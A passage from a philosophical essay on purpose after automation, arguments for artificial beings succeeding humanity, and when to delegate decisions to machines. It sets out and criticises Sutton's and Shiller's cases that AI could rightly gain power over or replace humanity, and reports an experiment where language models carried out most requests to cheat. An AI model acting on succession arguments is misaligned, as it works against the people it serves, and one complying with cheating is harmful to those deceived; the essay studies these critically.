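The comparison fails for most of the life that Danaher recommends. A woman who wins a chess tournament has really beaten her opponents, and she knows that it was a game. Her skills and friendships are real too. In *Virtual Reality and the Meaning of Life*, Danaher argues that even a virtual life can be meaningful, which is easier to accept if the other players are real people. The comparison applies better to a suggestion in the Astral Codex Ten review that a bored Utopian might live for a century as Napoleon, with little or no memory of his past. He would wrongly believe that he was conquering Europe.

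Nozick also imagined a "result machine", which produces in the world whatever results a person would have produced. This is much closer to AI that does all the necessary work. The vaccines are real and the children recover, but the scientist who would have developed the vaccines plays no part. Nozick objected to machines that live people's lives for them. Games partly meet this objection, because a scientist who plays them instead of working still lives her own life, but her playing doesn't save any child's life.

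It isn't clear how much she should mind. If she went into medicine so that children would recover, she has what she wanted. It is less admirable for a firefighter to regret that there are no more fires than merely to miss the fire station. She can reply that she never wanted children to be ill, only to help if they were. That is fair, and her loss is real, but it would be a poor reason to withhold the vaccine.

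### What the view takes for granted

Danaher assumes that people share fairly in the wealth that machines create. Bostrom assumes that humanity develops superintelligence safely and governs it well, and he told Greenberg that the book "brackets" the problems of aligning and governing AI. These assumptions are fair in an argument about purpose, because we can ask whether a life would be good without knowing how to achieve it. If they hold, the doctor can play her cello without worrying that somebody will cut off her income.

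But Kulveit and colleagues fear that institutions will stop serving people they no longer need, and the case for games does not address this fear. If the state stopped paying the doctor, she could not put pressure on it by refusing to play chess, because the state does not need her to play.

Danaher hopes that people freed from work would have more time for politics, as the leisured classes of Greece and Rome did. But those classes drew their power from land, slaves and military service, not from leisure. People freed from work would have time to attend meetings but might have no way to enforce their decisions.

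Danaher makes the problem worse by suggesting that people may have a duty to step aside where machines do more good, just as it would be wrong to insist on driving if self-driving cars were safer. If AI also governed better than voters do, then by the same reasoning citizens should stop governing. Danaher could make an exception for politics, for the reason Krook gave against rule by even a benevolent AI. Citizens might then have to decide whether to allow zones where climbers can risk death with no possibility of rescue, a question the Astral Codex Ten review mentions. But citizens who decided such things would be doing necessary work, and they would need good judgement to do it well.

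## The view that artificial successors could rightly take humanity's place

Danaher and Bostrom assume that people will still be around to play the games. Supporters of succession question whether people need to be. They suggest that if artificial beings could think, love and make discoveries at least as well as people do, the end of humanity might be like one generation giving way to the next. They therefore reject premise (4), that we ought not to risk losing human judgement.

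### Moravec's children and Sutton's four steps

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the view its best-known image in *Mind Children* (1988), which describes machines that could carry culture forward by themselves as the children of our minds. People inherit language, tools and knowledge as well as genes, and Moravec thought this cultural inheritance now mattered more. He expected people to benefit from the machines' work for a while and then fade away, as elderly parents do. The New Atlantis quotes his description of a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny", which he did not mean as a warning.

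Most parents are glad that their children will outlive them, and many hope to be surpassed, but they have a fair idea of what a child's life will be like. One of Moravec's imagined successors is a "bush robot", whose arms branch into ever smaller arms until it has about a trillion of them, and which can break up into a cloud of tiny fliers. The New Atlantis objects that we can't judge whether such a being's life is better than ours, because whatever attracts us in it is a projection of our own wishes. A distant lemur-like ancestor, put into our world, would feel only fear and confusion. Our lives may still be better than the lemur's, but anyone who recommends successors because they would live better has to describe lives that we can understand.

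Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on how machines learn by trial and error, argues that succession is coming anyway. He set out four steps in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organisation runs the world, and people don't agree on how to run it.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
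4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession to AI, or to people augmented by AI, is inevitable. The weakest step in his argument is that greater intelligence leads to power. The cleverest people rarely rule, because power also depends on money, armies and loyalty. But people control chimpanzees, so a large enough difference in intelligence may matter more than a small one. His conclusion is also broad, since it would be true even if people with brain implants were still in charge.

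Succession could be inevitable and still be bad, and Sutton grants that some forms of it would be bad. He nevertheless encourages people to welcome it. He told Patel that, from "the point of view of the universe", it begins a new stage after dust, stars and life. On his account, the new stage is different because designers understand what they design, whereas people can produce intelligent children without understanding how intelligence works. By that test, today's AI hardly belongs to the new stage, because its developers train it without fully understanding how it works. Sutton thinks it is up to us whether to regard AIs as offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified.

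Patel replied that kinship wouldn't settle the matter, since the Nazis were human and nobody would happily hand power to a generation of them. He added that a Russian who disliked the tsar still had reason to ask what kind of change was being proposed. Sutton answered that most people have little control over the world as it is, and that any change should be voluntary. This second point fits badly with his fourth step, in which more intelligent beings gain power whether or not anyone else agrees.

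### Who holds the view

Sutton has made similar statements for years. Amii (2022), the Alberta research institute that he advises, summarised a keynote in which he urged people to understand intelligence well enough to "create (or become) beings of greater intelligence". In the abstract of a February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) wrote that AI can be seen as the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe. According to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*, he has also told an audience to embrace AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure", though he called philosophy just a hobby.

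These statements show that one leading researcher holds the view, but not how many others do. Another famous example comes second-hand from Elon Musk, who has said that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called him a "speciesist" for siding with humanity.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the view is uncommon. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the arguments about AI that guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic, but the two sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks people can manage the risk and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks they can't, yet both treat human extinction as unacceptable. If many of the optimists had welcomed succession, the two sides would probably have disagreed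 more about whether extinction would be bad. But Fridman's guests aren't a representative sample of AI researchers, and people who welcome succession may prefer not to say so.

### Shiller's argument

The most careful case for succession doesn't depend on its being inevitable. The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that people ought to bring it about:

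1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness.
2. These beings could have much better lives than we do, because their designers could leave out ageing, cruelty and self-defeating desires.
3. Land, energy and materials are limited, and they would support better lives if artificial beings had them.
4. A being's material and ancestry don't matter morally.
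5. If people can greatly improve the lives of future generations at a comparatively small cost to themselves, they should, even if this changes who will exist.
6. Therefore, once such beings are possible, humanity should let itself die out and leave its resources to them.

Shiller rules out force and suicide. Each generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last people would have one another and their artificial progeny for company. He wouldn't bar anyone from having children. He claims that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing", but leaves open whether it would be wrong for humanity to continue to exist.

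Shiller defends the fifth premise by comparing it with a duty that most people already accept. Suppose a country burns coal for its own comfort and leaves a hot, poor world for those born in 200 years. With a different policy, different couples would have met and had different children, so those people owe their existence to the policy. Most of us still think the policy is wrong. Shiller infers that we ought to prefer a future with better lives to one with worse lives, whoever lives them. If so, he sees no good reason to limit the duty to not making the future worse, rather than extending it to making the future better.

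Shiller's proposal would not require anyone alive to make way for artificial successors, so it does not conflict with the view that people who must not ruin the world may still refuse to give up their place in it to happier beings. Instead, people would leave the world to promising artificial successors rather than to their own children, or would never have children. Many people would consider that a very large sacrifice, and Shiller's principle applies only if the sacrifice is comparatively small.

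Some people object that hardship gives life depth. Shiller answers that designers could include the right amount of it, and that human beings are unlikely to have that amount by luck. We don't teach our children to handle money badly so that they will appreciate being solvent later. Others would rather improve human beings than replace them. He thinks it is probably easier to design a new body than to repair one that nobody designed, and even perfected people would need farmland. He tells those who value diversity that artificial beings could vary more than we do, and that humanity could survive as a token number of people in small communities.

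The argument may support a conclusion that most of us find repugnant. Suppose one human population could live much better than another on the same land. By similar reasoning, it would be good and decent for the worse-off population to have no children and leave its land to the better-off one. Colonists have said similar things about the people whose land they wanted. Shiller could answer that we should improve the worse-off population's circumstances instead, but his opponents say something similar about humanity. His successors would also have to make way as soon as somebody designed something better. Shiller acknowledges that readers may take the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions.

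### Would anyone be there?

This view depends most on the assumption that the successors would be conscious. If they weren't, they could still run farms and write novels, but their lives would not be good or bad for them, and on Shiller's own view the world would have lost everything that matters.

Suppose a human future is worth 1, and an artificial one is worth *v* if the successors are conscious and nothing if they aren't. If *q* is the probability that they are conscious, replacement has the higher expected value whenever *qv* is greater than 1. If their lives would be ten times as good as ours, any probability above 10 per cent is enough. A 15 per cent chance would then justify replacing humanity, despite an 85 per cent risk of leaving a planet on which nobody feels anything. Jonas holds that we have a duty to keep a future humanity in existence, which would forbid the gamble whatever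 the probability, and I suspect few supporters of succession would accept a risk that high.

Replacing people slowly wouldn't reduce the risk. People can usually stop a gradual change when they see that it is doing harm, but here they might not be able to see the harm, because an unconscious system that had learned from human writing could describe feeling joy as movingly as a conscious one.

Shiller sketches an argument that artificial minds could be conscious. If engineers can reproduce what neurons do, they can build creatures that act as we do. We attribute experiences to animals because they behave like us as a result of similar processes, so we should do the same for these creatures. The argument is stronger for a close copy of a brain than for a language model, which produces similar words by a different process. Shiller calls it "a very reasonable stance" that we could never know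 whether an artificial mind existed. He replies that the moral question would remain, since we would still have to say what to do if we found out.

Until then, the uncertainty gives even supporters of succession a reason to wait, because if unconscious machines replaced humanity, nobody would be left to correct the mistake. If the successors could flourish for a million years, spending another thousand years investigating whether they were conscious would take up only 0.1 per cent of that time. The possibility that a machine can suffer is a reason not to torment it, but a poor reason to let it replace humanity.

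### Loyalty to humanity

Suppose scientists do establish that the artificial beings are conscious, and that nobody is killed or deceived. Over two centuries, more and more couples choose to raise artificial children, who are kind, funny and rarely ill. The last woman on Earth dies in her sleep at 94, with her artificial great-nieces in the next room.

Humanity could hardly end by free choice alone. If a tenth of couples went on having human children, and those children did the same, humanity would not end. It would end only if every community agreed to stop having human children, or if something else, such as the price of land, prevented people from having them. But the case of a freely chosen end helps show what could be wrong with succession apart from force.

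The British philosopher Bernard Williams defended a preference for human beings in his lecture *The Human Prejudice*, published in 2006, after his death. He thought that philosophers who compare this preference with racism are making "an attempt to project human attitudes onto the universe", as he put it in a description on the University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice* page. The universe has no point of view from which anything matters, so Sutton cannot adopt it, but human beings do matter to human beings. Someone who replies that only happiness or intelligence matters has to explain why, and if the reason is that we care about them, we care about humanity too.

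Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, explains how Williams distinguished preferring humans from racism. Racists usually either give no reason for discriminating or give one, such as a claim about intelligence, that turns out to be a rationalisation. But people openly give "it's a human being" as a reason that needs no further support. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objects that a racist could treat race in the same way. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes actually work, and that Williams admitted the difference doesn't rule out that preferring humans is a prejudice.

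This answer is fair to Williams, but it leaves open which group loyalties are acceptable, a question raised in the College of Charleston course notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*. One reply is that loyalty to humanity has mostly widened people's concern, since it protects prisoners and foreigners who may have no other claim on us, whereas racism narrows it. That reply would be weaker in a world with artificial people, who could speak for themselves. Williams observed that oppressed human groups eventually do this, while animals never will.

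Williams also imagined wise aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us. He thought humans could resist them out of loyalty to their species, as a people might defend its culture against assimilation. The 94-year-old faces no invader, but loyalty still gives her neighbours a reason to have human children, much as Welsh speakers have a reason to pass on Welsh. The neighbours would do nothing wrong by not having human children, just as a Welsh-speaking couple do nothing wrong by bringing up their children in English.

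Loyalty to humanity may not even exclude the old woman's great-nieces. Savulescu imagines that we discover half the people we know are silicon-based. Grau thinks we would go on counting them as human, because the ordinary idea of a human being isn't about genes. By the same reasoning, great-nieces who grew up in the family, quarrelled with their sisters and will miss the old woman might be human in the sense that matters to Williams. Williams's argument gives people a good reason to refuse a world of bush robots, but much less reason to refuse successors like these.

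### Keeping what is valuable

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something better could replace it. If you destroy a fine statue to make a slightly finer one, you treat the first as a mere container for beauty. Shiller arguably treats people the same way, as containers for well-being.

Cohen's bias can be outweighed. Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, expresses it as a formula. Let *x* be the value of the existing thing, *y* the value of its replacement and Δ the extra weight the existing thing has because it exists. One should replace the existing thing only if *y* − *x* is greater than Δ. If a human future is worth 100 and Δ is 30, the successors' future has to be worth more than 130. The formula doesn't fix the size of Δ, so Shiller can say that his successors would be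 good enough to replace us.

Bader also points out that the replacement gains the same protection once it exists. People might have good reason to regret a coming exchange and equally good reason to be glad of the result afterward. In an entirely artificial world, Cohen's bias could therefore count against bringing humanity back.

The statue also differs from the people in the gradual case, because somebody smashes the statue, whereas the old woman lives out her life and would have died in any case. The bias could instead protect humanity as a whole, which, like a college, continues while its members change. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, takes one of Cohen's favourite examples, All Souls College in Oxford, and imagines that it admits undergraduates, hosts children's birthday parties and becomes a Christian rock label. Cohen would surely want to reverse these changes,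 but a bias towards what exists favours whatever the college has become. The bias would slow a gradual replacement of humanity, but at each stage it would defend the existing mixture of people and machines.

Nebel prefers to base conservatism on concern for beings whose lives can go well or badly. That concern gives a clear reason not to kill one person to make room for a happier one. But it seems to give no reason to object in the old woman's case, unless humanity has a good of its own apart from the good of its members.

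Cohen's idea of personal value fits the case better. People also value a thing because of its relation to them, as a widow values her own wedding ring over an equally good one. They can likewise value humanity because it is theirs, without claiming that it is better than anything else. But if the last generations no longer valued it in this way, personal value would give them no reason to continue humanity.

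### Needing people to come after us

Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, asks what we would lose if nobody lived after us. By "afterlife" he means the lives of other people after our own deaths. In one of his scenarios, you will live to a normal age, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth soon after you die. We find meaning in life although we know we will die (course notes, Pomona College), but Scheffler thinks knowing about the asteroid would fill us with despair. According to a handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019), he notes that we would be dismayed before working out whether the event was good or bad on balance. He takes this as evidence that valuing something includes wanting it to last.

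Scheffler's other scenario is closer to gradual replacement: everyone becomes infertile, so nobody dies early but no one else is born. He expects that much of what people do, including cancer research, political reform and perhaps art, "would come to matter to us less" (quoted in Cholbi 2015). The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought this exaggerated, because people could still enjoy music and whatever else they value for its own sake.

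If Scheffler is even partly right, succession would seriously harm the last human generations, which is a problem for Shiller because his principle requires the harm to be comparatively small. Shiller thinks those generations needn't feel anguish or loneliness. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher gives a reason to agree with him, which is that artificial offspring could themselves be the "human-like lives" that continue after we die. He thinks creating them could make our own lives more meaningful.

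Scheffler's argument then depends on what the successors are like. Suppose the old woman spent forty years on a dictionary of a dying language. Her work continues if her great-nieces finish the dictionary and argue about the entries, but if they have no use for human languages, it ends with her as surely as if the asteroid had struck. Some projects could not continue even if the successors cared about them. A Catholic who hopes that people will always receive the sacraments would not be consoled by artificial beings that the Church considered incapable of receiving them.

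Danaher discusses only creating artificial offspring, which people could do without dying out. A couple can value an artificial daughter and still want a human grandson, so Scheffler's argument may support having artificial descendants alongside human ones. The argument becomes a reason to have no human descendants only when combined with Shiller's claim about scarce resources.

### Merging with machines

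In a merger with machines, people change themselves bit by bit, and no one is replaced. Moravec imagined a robot surgeon that replaces a conscious patient's brain, layer by layer, with a computer simulation. At each stage, the patient presses a button to compare the simulation with his own tissue and notices no difference. Eventually his skull is empty and his mind runs on a machine. Moravec thought the patient would survive because he took a person to be a pattern and believed that the tissue carrying it does not matter.

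Preserving the pattern may not be enough for the patient to survive. If a machine copied his brain without damaging it, there would be two of him, and the copy's existence would not reassure the original if doctors then proposed to kill him. The New Atlantis adds that a machine with perfect memory, different senses and much faster thoughts would resemble its human original about as closely as an adult resembles the baby she once was. That degree of change may not mean the original is lost, since the baby survives in the ordinary sense and few adults mourn the baby they were.

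Even if the patient survives, his life may stop being human. On a biological test, this happens when he has no living cells left, or perhaps when he can no longer have children with other human beings. That test gives too much weight to what the body is made of, since a woman with an artificial heart is as human as anyone. It also misses the losses that most worry defenders of the replacement claim. An implant that restores a stroke patient's speech leaves her able to reason, choose, care and take responsibility for her actions. But an implant that determined which of her desires she acted on would take away much of her ability to choose, even with nearly all her neurons still in place.

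Copying would make the idea of a human life even harder to apply. Sutton suggests that a digital mind might send a copy of itself to study something on the other side of the planet and then reabsorb it. He warned Patel that the returning material might contain viruses or hidden goals that would change the mind or take it over. If a woman's copy cheated somebody in Jakarta and she then absorbed its memories, she would remember committing the fraud even though she had been at home. The law could hold her liable, as it holds a firm liable for its employees. But if thousands of minds divided and merged every day, there might be no one in particular to blame, forgive or marry.

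At that point people would have lost much of what makes a life distinctively human, even if everyone were conscious and happy. They would probably have reached it through many small changes, each with some benefit. Anyone who wants to merge with machines and remain human therefore has to decide in advance which changes to refuse, while she can still judge them as a human being.

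## When it is right to hand a judgement to a machine

Software already makes decisions about many people. A bank may use it to refuse a loan, or a warehouse to choose whom to dismiss. Defenders and critics of the replacement claim disagree about when it is right to delegate such decisions.

### The case for the more accurate judge

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting what someone will do. An expert can form a view from everything he knows about the person, or a clerk can enter a few facts into a fixed formula. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both, on questions such as whether a student would pass a course or a prisoner would break parole. In all but one, the formula did at least as well as the expert.

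In 2000 William Grove and four colleagues published a meta-analysis of 136 comparisons between expert judgement and a formula in medicine, psychology and related fields. The formula did clearly better in nearly half of them, the experts did clearly better in eight, and the two did about equally well in the rest. On average the formula was about 10 per cent more accurate, and its advantage was larger when the experts had interviewed the person first.

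These formulas were far simpler than today's AI. The psychologist Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that even a formula that gives every relevant fact the same weight often beats an expert. One reason is consistency, since an expert may weigh the same facts differently from one day to the next. Experts also seldom learn that they were wrong. For example, a parole board that keeps a man in prison never finds out how he would have behaved outside.

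Meehl recognised that people should sometimes overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. But Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reported in 1989 that experts who were free to overrule a formula found too many exceptions, and usually did worse than if they had followed it.

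The moral argument for delegation starts from these findings. If a city's social workers wrongly take 100 children a year from safe homes, and software would take 50, keeping the social workers in charge means that 50 more children a year are taken from their families. Anyone who wants to keep them in charge owes those families a justification, and it isn't enough to say that people should make important decisions.

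However, the studies tested predictions, not the decisions that follow from them. A formula may give a prisoner a 30 per cent chance of reoffending, but somebody still has to judge whether that is too high to release him. The record of results can also mislead, because courts and police record arrests and convictions rather than crimes, so a formula may learn where the police patrol. Meehl's findings are a strong reason to let software make the estimate, but they are a reason to let it make the decision only if people have first settled what counts as a good decision.

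### Who answers for a mistake

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap, in which a machine does harm and no one can fairly be held responsible. People usually blame the manufacturer or operator because they could have known what the machine would do and prevented it. But neither can predict the behaviour of a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory, so Matthias thought it unfair to blame them.

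Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in his paper *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers had warned that it might act unpredictably, and the officer who sent it didn't choose the target. Punishing the aircraft would make no sense. Sparrow held that an army may fight only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes, and concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

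Spiegel (2024) reports in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* that most philosophers deny that AI can be held accountable, because it has no real goals of its own and so nobody can expect it to justify what it does.

Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), he points out that holding someone responsible covers several practices, including demanding an explanation and imposing a penalty. People can still do many of these things when no individual fully deserves blame. They can make the company explain itself and pay compensation, and they can correct the machine or withdraw it.

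The law has long dealt with unpredictable things in this way. In many countries, the owner of a dangerous dog must pay for a bite he couldn't have foreseen, because he chose to keep the dog. A hospital that knowingly installs software whose errors it can't fully predict has also chosen to take a risk. But compensation may not satisfy the families of Sparrow's soldiers, who want to know that someone did wrong and will be punished for it. Tigard is right that they can demand an answer from the army, but the army may truthfully say that nobody made the decision they are asking about.

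An institution can reduce the problem by deciding, before it uses a machine, who will answer for it, and that person must be someone who could have affected the result. The clinicians whose names appear on Utah's acne prescriptions did not write them, and it would be unfair to blame one of them for a prescription that no physician had reviewed. If nobody with real control over a system is willing to answer for it, that is a good reason not to use it.

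### The claim to reasons

It can be hard to find out how a credit score was calculated. A lender refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave it negative information about her, according to *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the European Union's highest court. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held about her and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described in broad terms how it calculated scores. It refused to disclose the factors it had used or their weights, which it called a trade secret, and said its clients made the actual decisions. But a lender generally doesn't know how SCHUFA arrived at a score, so it can't explain the score either.

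Reasons are useful to someone in her position. If she knew that the score depended on a phone bill recorded as unpaid, she could show that she had paid it. Many people also think an institution that refuses someone something important owes her a justification, whether or not she can use it.

People's explanations of their own judgements are unreliable. In an experiment Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published in 1977, shoppers choosing between four identical pairs of stockings strongly favoured the pair on the far right and explained that it was better made. Similarly, a bank manager who dislikes a customer's accent may sincerely tell her that her income is too low. With software, an investigator can at least change one fact, run the case again and see whether the result changes.

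But an explanation from the manager also commits him. If he tells the customer that her income is too low and she brings payslips showing otherwise, he has to change his decision or find another reason, and if he keeps finding new reasons he will look dishonest. This helps her even if his first reason wasn't the true one. An explanation written by software helps her in the same way only if somebody at the bank has to act on her reply. Her claim is therefore mainly against the bank, which could meet it while letting software make the first decision.

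### Rule by systems that citizens cannot follow

When a government makes a decision, every citizen has a claim to understand it, not only the person it affects. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher worried that rule by algorithms, which he calls algocracy, could keep citizens from doing so. He starts from the view that a public decision is legitimate only if citizens can understand and take part in how it is made, even if the results are good. The philosopher David Estlund had similarly argued against rule by the wise, on the ground that even if some people know better, others may reasonably deny that this is enough reason to obey them.

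Danaher separates secrecy from opacity. A government that secretly collects data on its citizens can disclose that it does so. Opacity is harder to fix, because publishing a system's code doesn't help if nobody can work out why the system reaches its conclusions. Danaher considers whether people should resist such systems or find ways to live with them, and doubts that either would fully work.

Citizens already accept much that they don't understand, such as the models a central bank uses to set interest rates. They can do so partly because economists outside the bank understand the models well enough to criticise them in public. It is therefore more reasonable to require that someone independent of the government and the supplier can explain and criticise a system than to require that everyone understands it. A formula with six published factors easily meets this requirement, but a system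 that rewrites the rules for housing benefit in ways no official can follow does not, even if the new rules are better.

This objection is strongest where the state can compel people. It is weaker when someone lets an app they don't understand choose a film for them, because nobody's authority is at stake.

### Mercy

Aristotle noticed that laws are general and therefore give the wrong result in some cases. He thought a fair judge should then decide as the lawmaker would have if he had known the facts. Software that recognised unusual cases could perhaps do the same. Mercy requires more than this, because it means giving someone less than the punishment he deserves.

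Suppose a man admits to his third theft from a shop, and the law would justify sending him to prison. His wife died last month, so the magistrate lets him go with a warning, though he has no right to one. Software that gave a warning to every recently widowed thief would be applying a rule. On one view, that would not be mercy, because mercy has to come from somebody who could have withheld it, and perhaps from somebody who knows they may need it themselves one day.

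But mercy of this kind is often unfair. The magistrate may find it easier to imagine being a solicitor's son than a foreign labourer, and so give only the labourer six months. A rule for all bereaved defendants would treat the two men alike and probably spare more people.

A legal system can apply a rule and still leave room for mercy. Many countries let a president or monarch pardon people whom the courts have properly convicted. Similarly, a court could let software propose a sentence and allow a magistrate to reduce it, but not increase it, since mercy is no reason for a harsher sentence. The court could publish whose sentences she reduced so that others could check for favouritism.

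### What delegating does to the person who delegates

The objections so far concern the people affected by a machine's decisions. Delegation may also change the behaviour of the person who delegates. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine does the cheating for them.

In the first experiment, 597 people each reported ten rolls of a die that only they could see. They earned one US cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by overstating their rolls. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four ways of reporting.

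| Way of reporting | What the participant did | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | Reported each roll personally | 95% |
| Explicit rules | Told the machine which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Example data | Trained the machine on one of three sets of reports: honest, sometimes inflated, or always six | About 50% |
| A goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

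In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to use the machine. About half did, and they cheated at very similar rates.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's discomfort at seeing themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" has to put the lie into words, while turning a dial towards profit produces the same lie without stating it. Honesty also fell when people wrote explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected, so spelling out the instruction reduces the temptation but does not remove it.

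These results don't show that people ask machines to cheat more than they ask other people. In a third experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a machine. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for humans and those for machines. In a fourth, which involved reporting earnings for a tax that went to the Red Cross, participants asked machines to declare slightly less on average (82.9 per cent of earnings) than they asked people to declare (85.0 per cent).

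The larger difference was in how often people and models obeyed. People earned more if they followed the instructions, but they carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the requests to cheat fully. Four language models carried out about 60 per cent of such requests in the tax task and 95 per cent in the die task. Telling a model that it must not misreport the rolls "under any circumstances" reduced cheating most, particularly when the researchers added this to the user's own instruction. General reminders about fairness and integrity were less effective. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are old by now. Newer models may refuse more often, though GPT-4, the oldest of the four, was the easiest to restrain.

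The stakes in the die task were a few cents, and nobody lost anything if a participant lied. But an employer has much stronger reasons than these participants had to leave his wishes vague. He can tell a system to reduce the cost of absence without ever writing down that it should dismiss people with cancer. A personnel officer who understood what he wanted might refuse, as the Moscow police officers refused to storm the parliament. If software replaces her, the firm loses that safeguard, probably without having known it was there.

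Köbis and colleagues recommend that designers avoid ways of giving instructions that let people easily claim they did not know what the machine would do. They also want people to keep the option of not delegating. After trying both delegating the task and doing it themselves, 74 per cent of the participants in the third and fourth experiments said they would rather do it themselves in future.

### When the right to contest outweighs accuracy

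The argument from accuracy is based on how many mistakes are made in the initial decisions, but some institutions are better than others at correcting them. Imagine a benefits office that decides 1,000 claims a year. If its staff decide, they get 100 wrong. Claimants can find out why they were refused and argue with someone who can be persuaded to reverse the decision, so appeals correct 60 of these errors and leave 40.

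The office then buys software that gets only 50 claims wrong, half as many as before. But refused claimants can't tell which fact counted against them, and the officer who hears their appeals sees only a score. Appeals now correct 10 per cent of the errors, which leaves 45 people with the wrong decision, more than before the office bought the software.

In general, if a decision-maker makes *e* errors and appeals correct a share *c* of them, the number left is:

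*e*(1 − *c*)

The software would leave fewer errors than the staff only if appeals corrected more than 20 per cent of its errors, since 50 × (1 − 0.2) = 40. If its appeals worked as well as the old ones, only 20 errors would remain. The example is therefore a better argument for allowing a proper appeal against the software's decisions than for keeping people in charge of the first decision. How well human reviewers catch a machine's errors is a separate question.

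The example also treats a corrected error as if it did no harm. A claimant who waits eight months for her money may lose her flat. Suppose a corrected error does a fifth as much harm as a lasting one. The staff's mistakes then do as much harm as 52 lasting errors (40 + 60/5), and the software's do as much as 46 (45 + 5/5), so the software does less harm. With these figures, the staff do less harm only if a corrected error is less than one eleventh as bad as a lasting one. The right to contest a decision can therefore outweigh accuracy only if appeals are quick as well as effective.

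On the other hand, mistakes by a widely used system may repeatedly harm the same people. A man misjudged by one bank manager can try another bank. But if every bank in the country uses the same scoring system, and it scores him too low, they will all refuse him.

### Where the law draws the line

The best-known legal right to a human decision is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such a decision is still allowed if it is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In cases of contract or consent, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. A law that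 authorises automated decisions must also protect the people they affect.

The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid Article 22 by employing somebody to approve whatever the software recommends. The German woman's case was the CJEU's first ruling on the article's scope, as barristers at Cloisters explain in *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. SCHUFA left the final decision to lenders, but according to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU held that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise companies could escape the law by having one company calculate the score and another formally make the decision.

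The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody complains. By similar reasoning, a diagnostic system might count as making the decision when a doctor approves everything it recommends, though the case was about credit, not medicine.

Consent is a weaker protection than it looks, because someone who badly needs a loan will agree to almost anything. The law is also changing. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* records that Britain, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, has replaced Article 22 with new provisions. Under one of them, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*. On 21 October 2026, EU member states agreed their position on a wider revision of data protection law. They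 still have to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*.

California has taken a different approach with its No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 July 2027 (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer who relies on one "primarily" must have a person corroborate the decision, using the data behind the system's output or other evidence such as personnel files and interviews with witnesses. If the person can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that he relied on the system and whom to contact, and describe the data about her if she asks.

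The second rule is aimed at managers who sign whatever the software recommends. But the National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out that the act doesn't define "primarily relies", and predicts litigation over it. Once someone shows that an employer used such a system, the employer has to prove that he either didn't primarily rely on it or followed the rules. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which a large company might hardly notice, though courts can also award punitive damages.

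A reviewer may also corroborate a decision using the same data the system used. If a faulty scanner recorded a warehouse worker as idle for an hour, the reviewer can find that hour in the scanner's log and approve the dismissal. She might discover the fault if she spoke to him, but the act doesn't require her to, and it gives him no right to appeal. In the benefits office example, California's rule would mainly reduce errors in the first decision, while the right to contest in Article 22 would mainly help to correct them.

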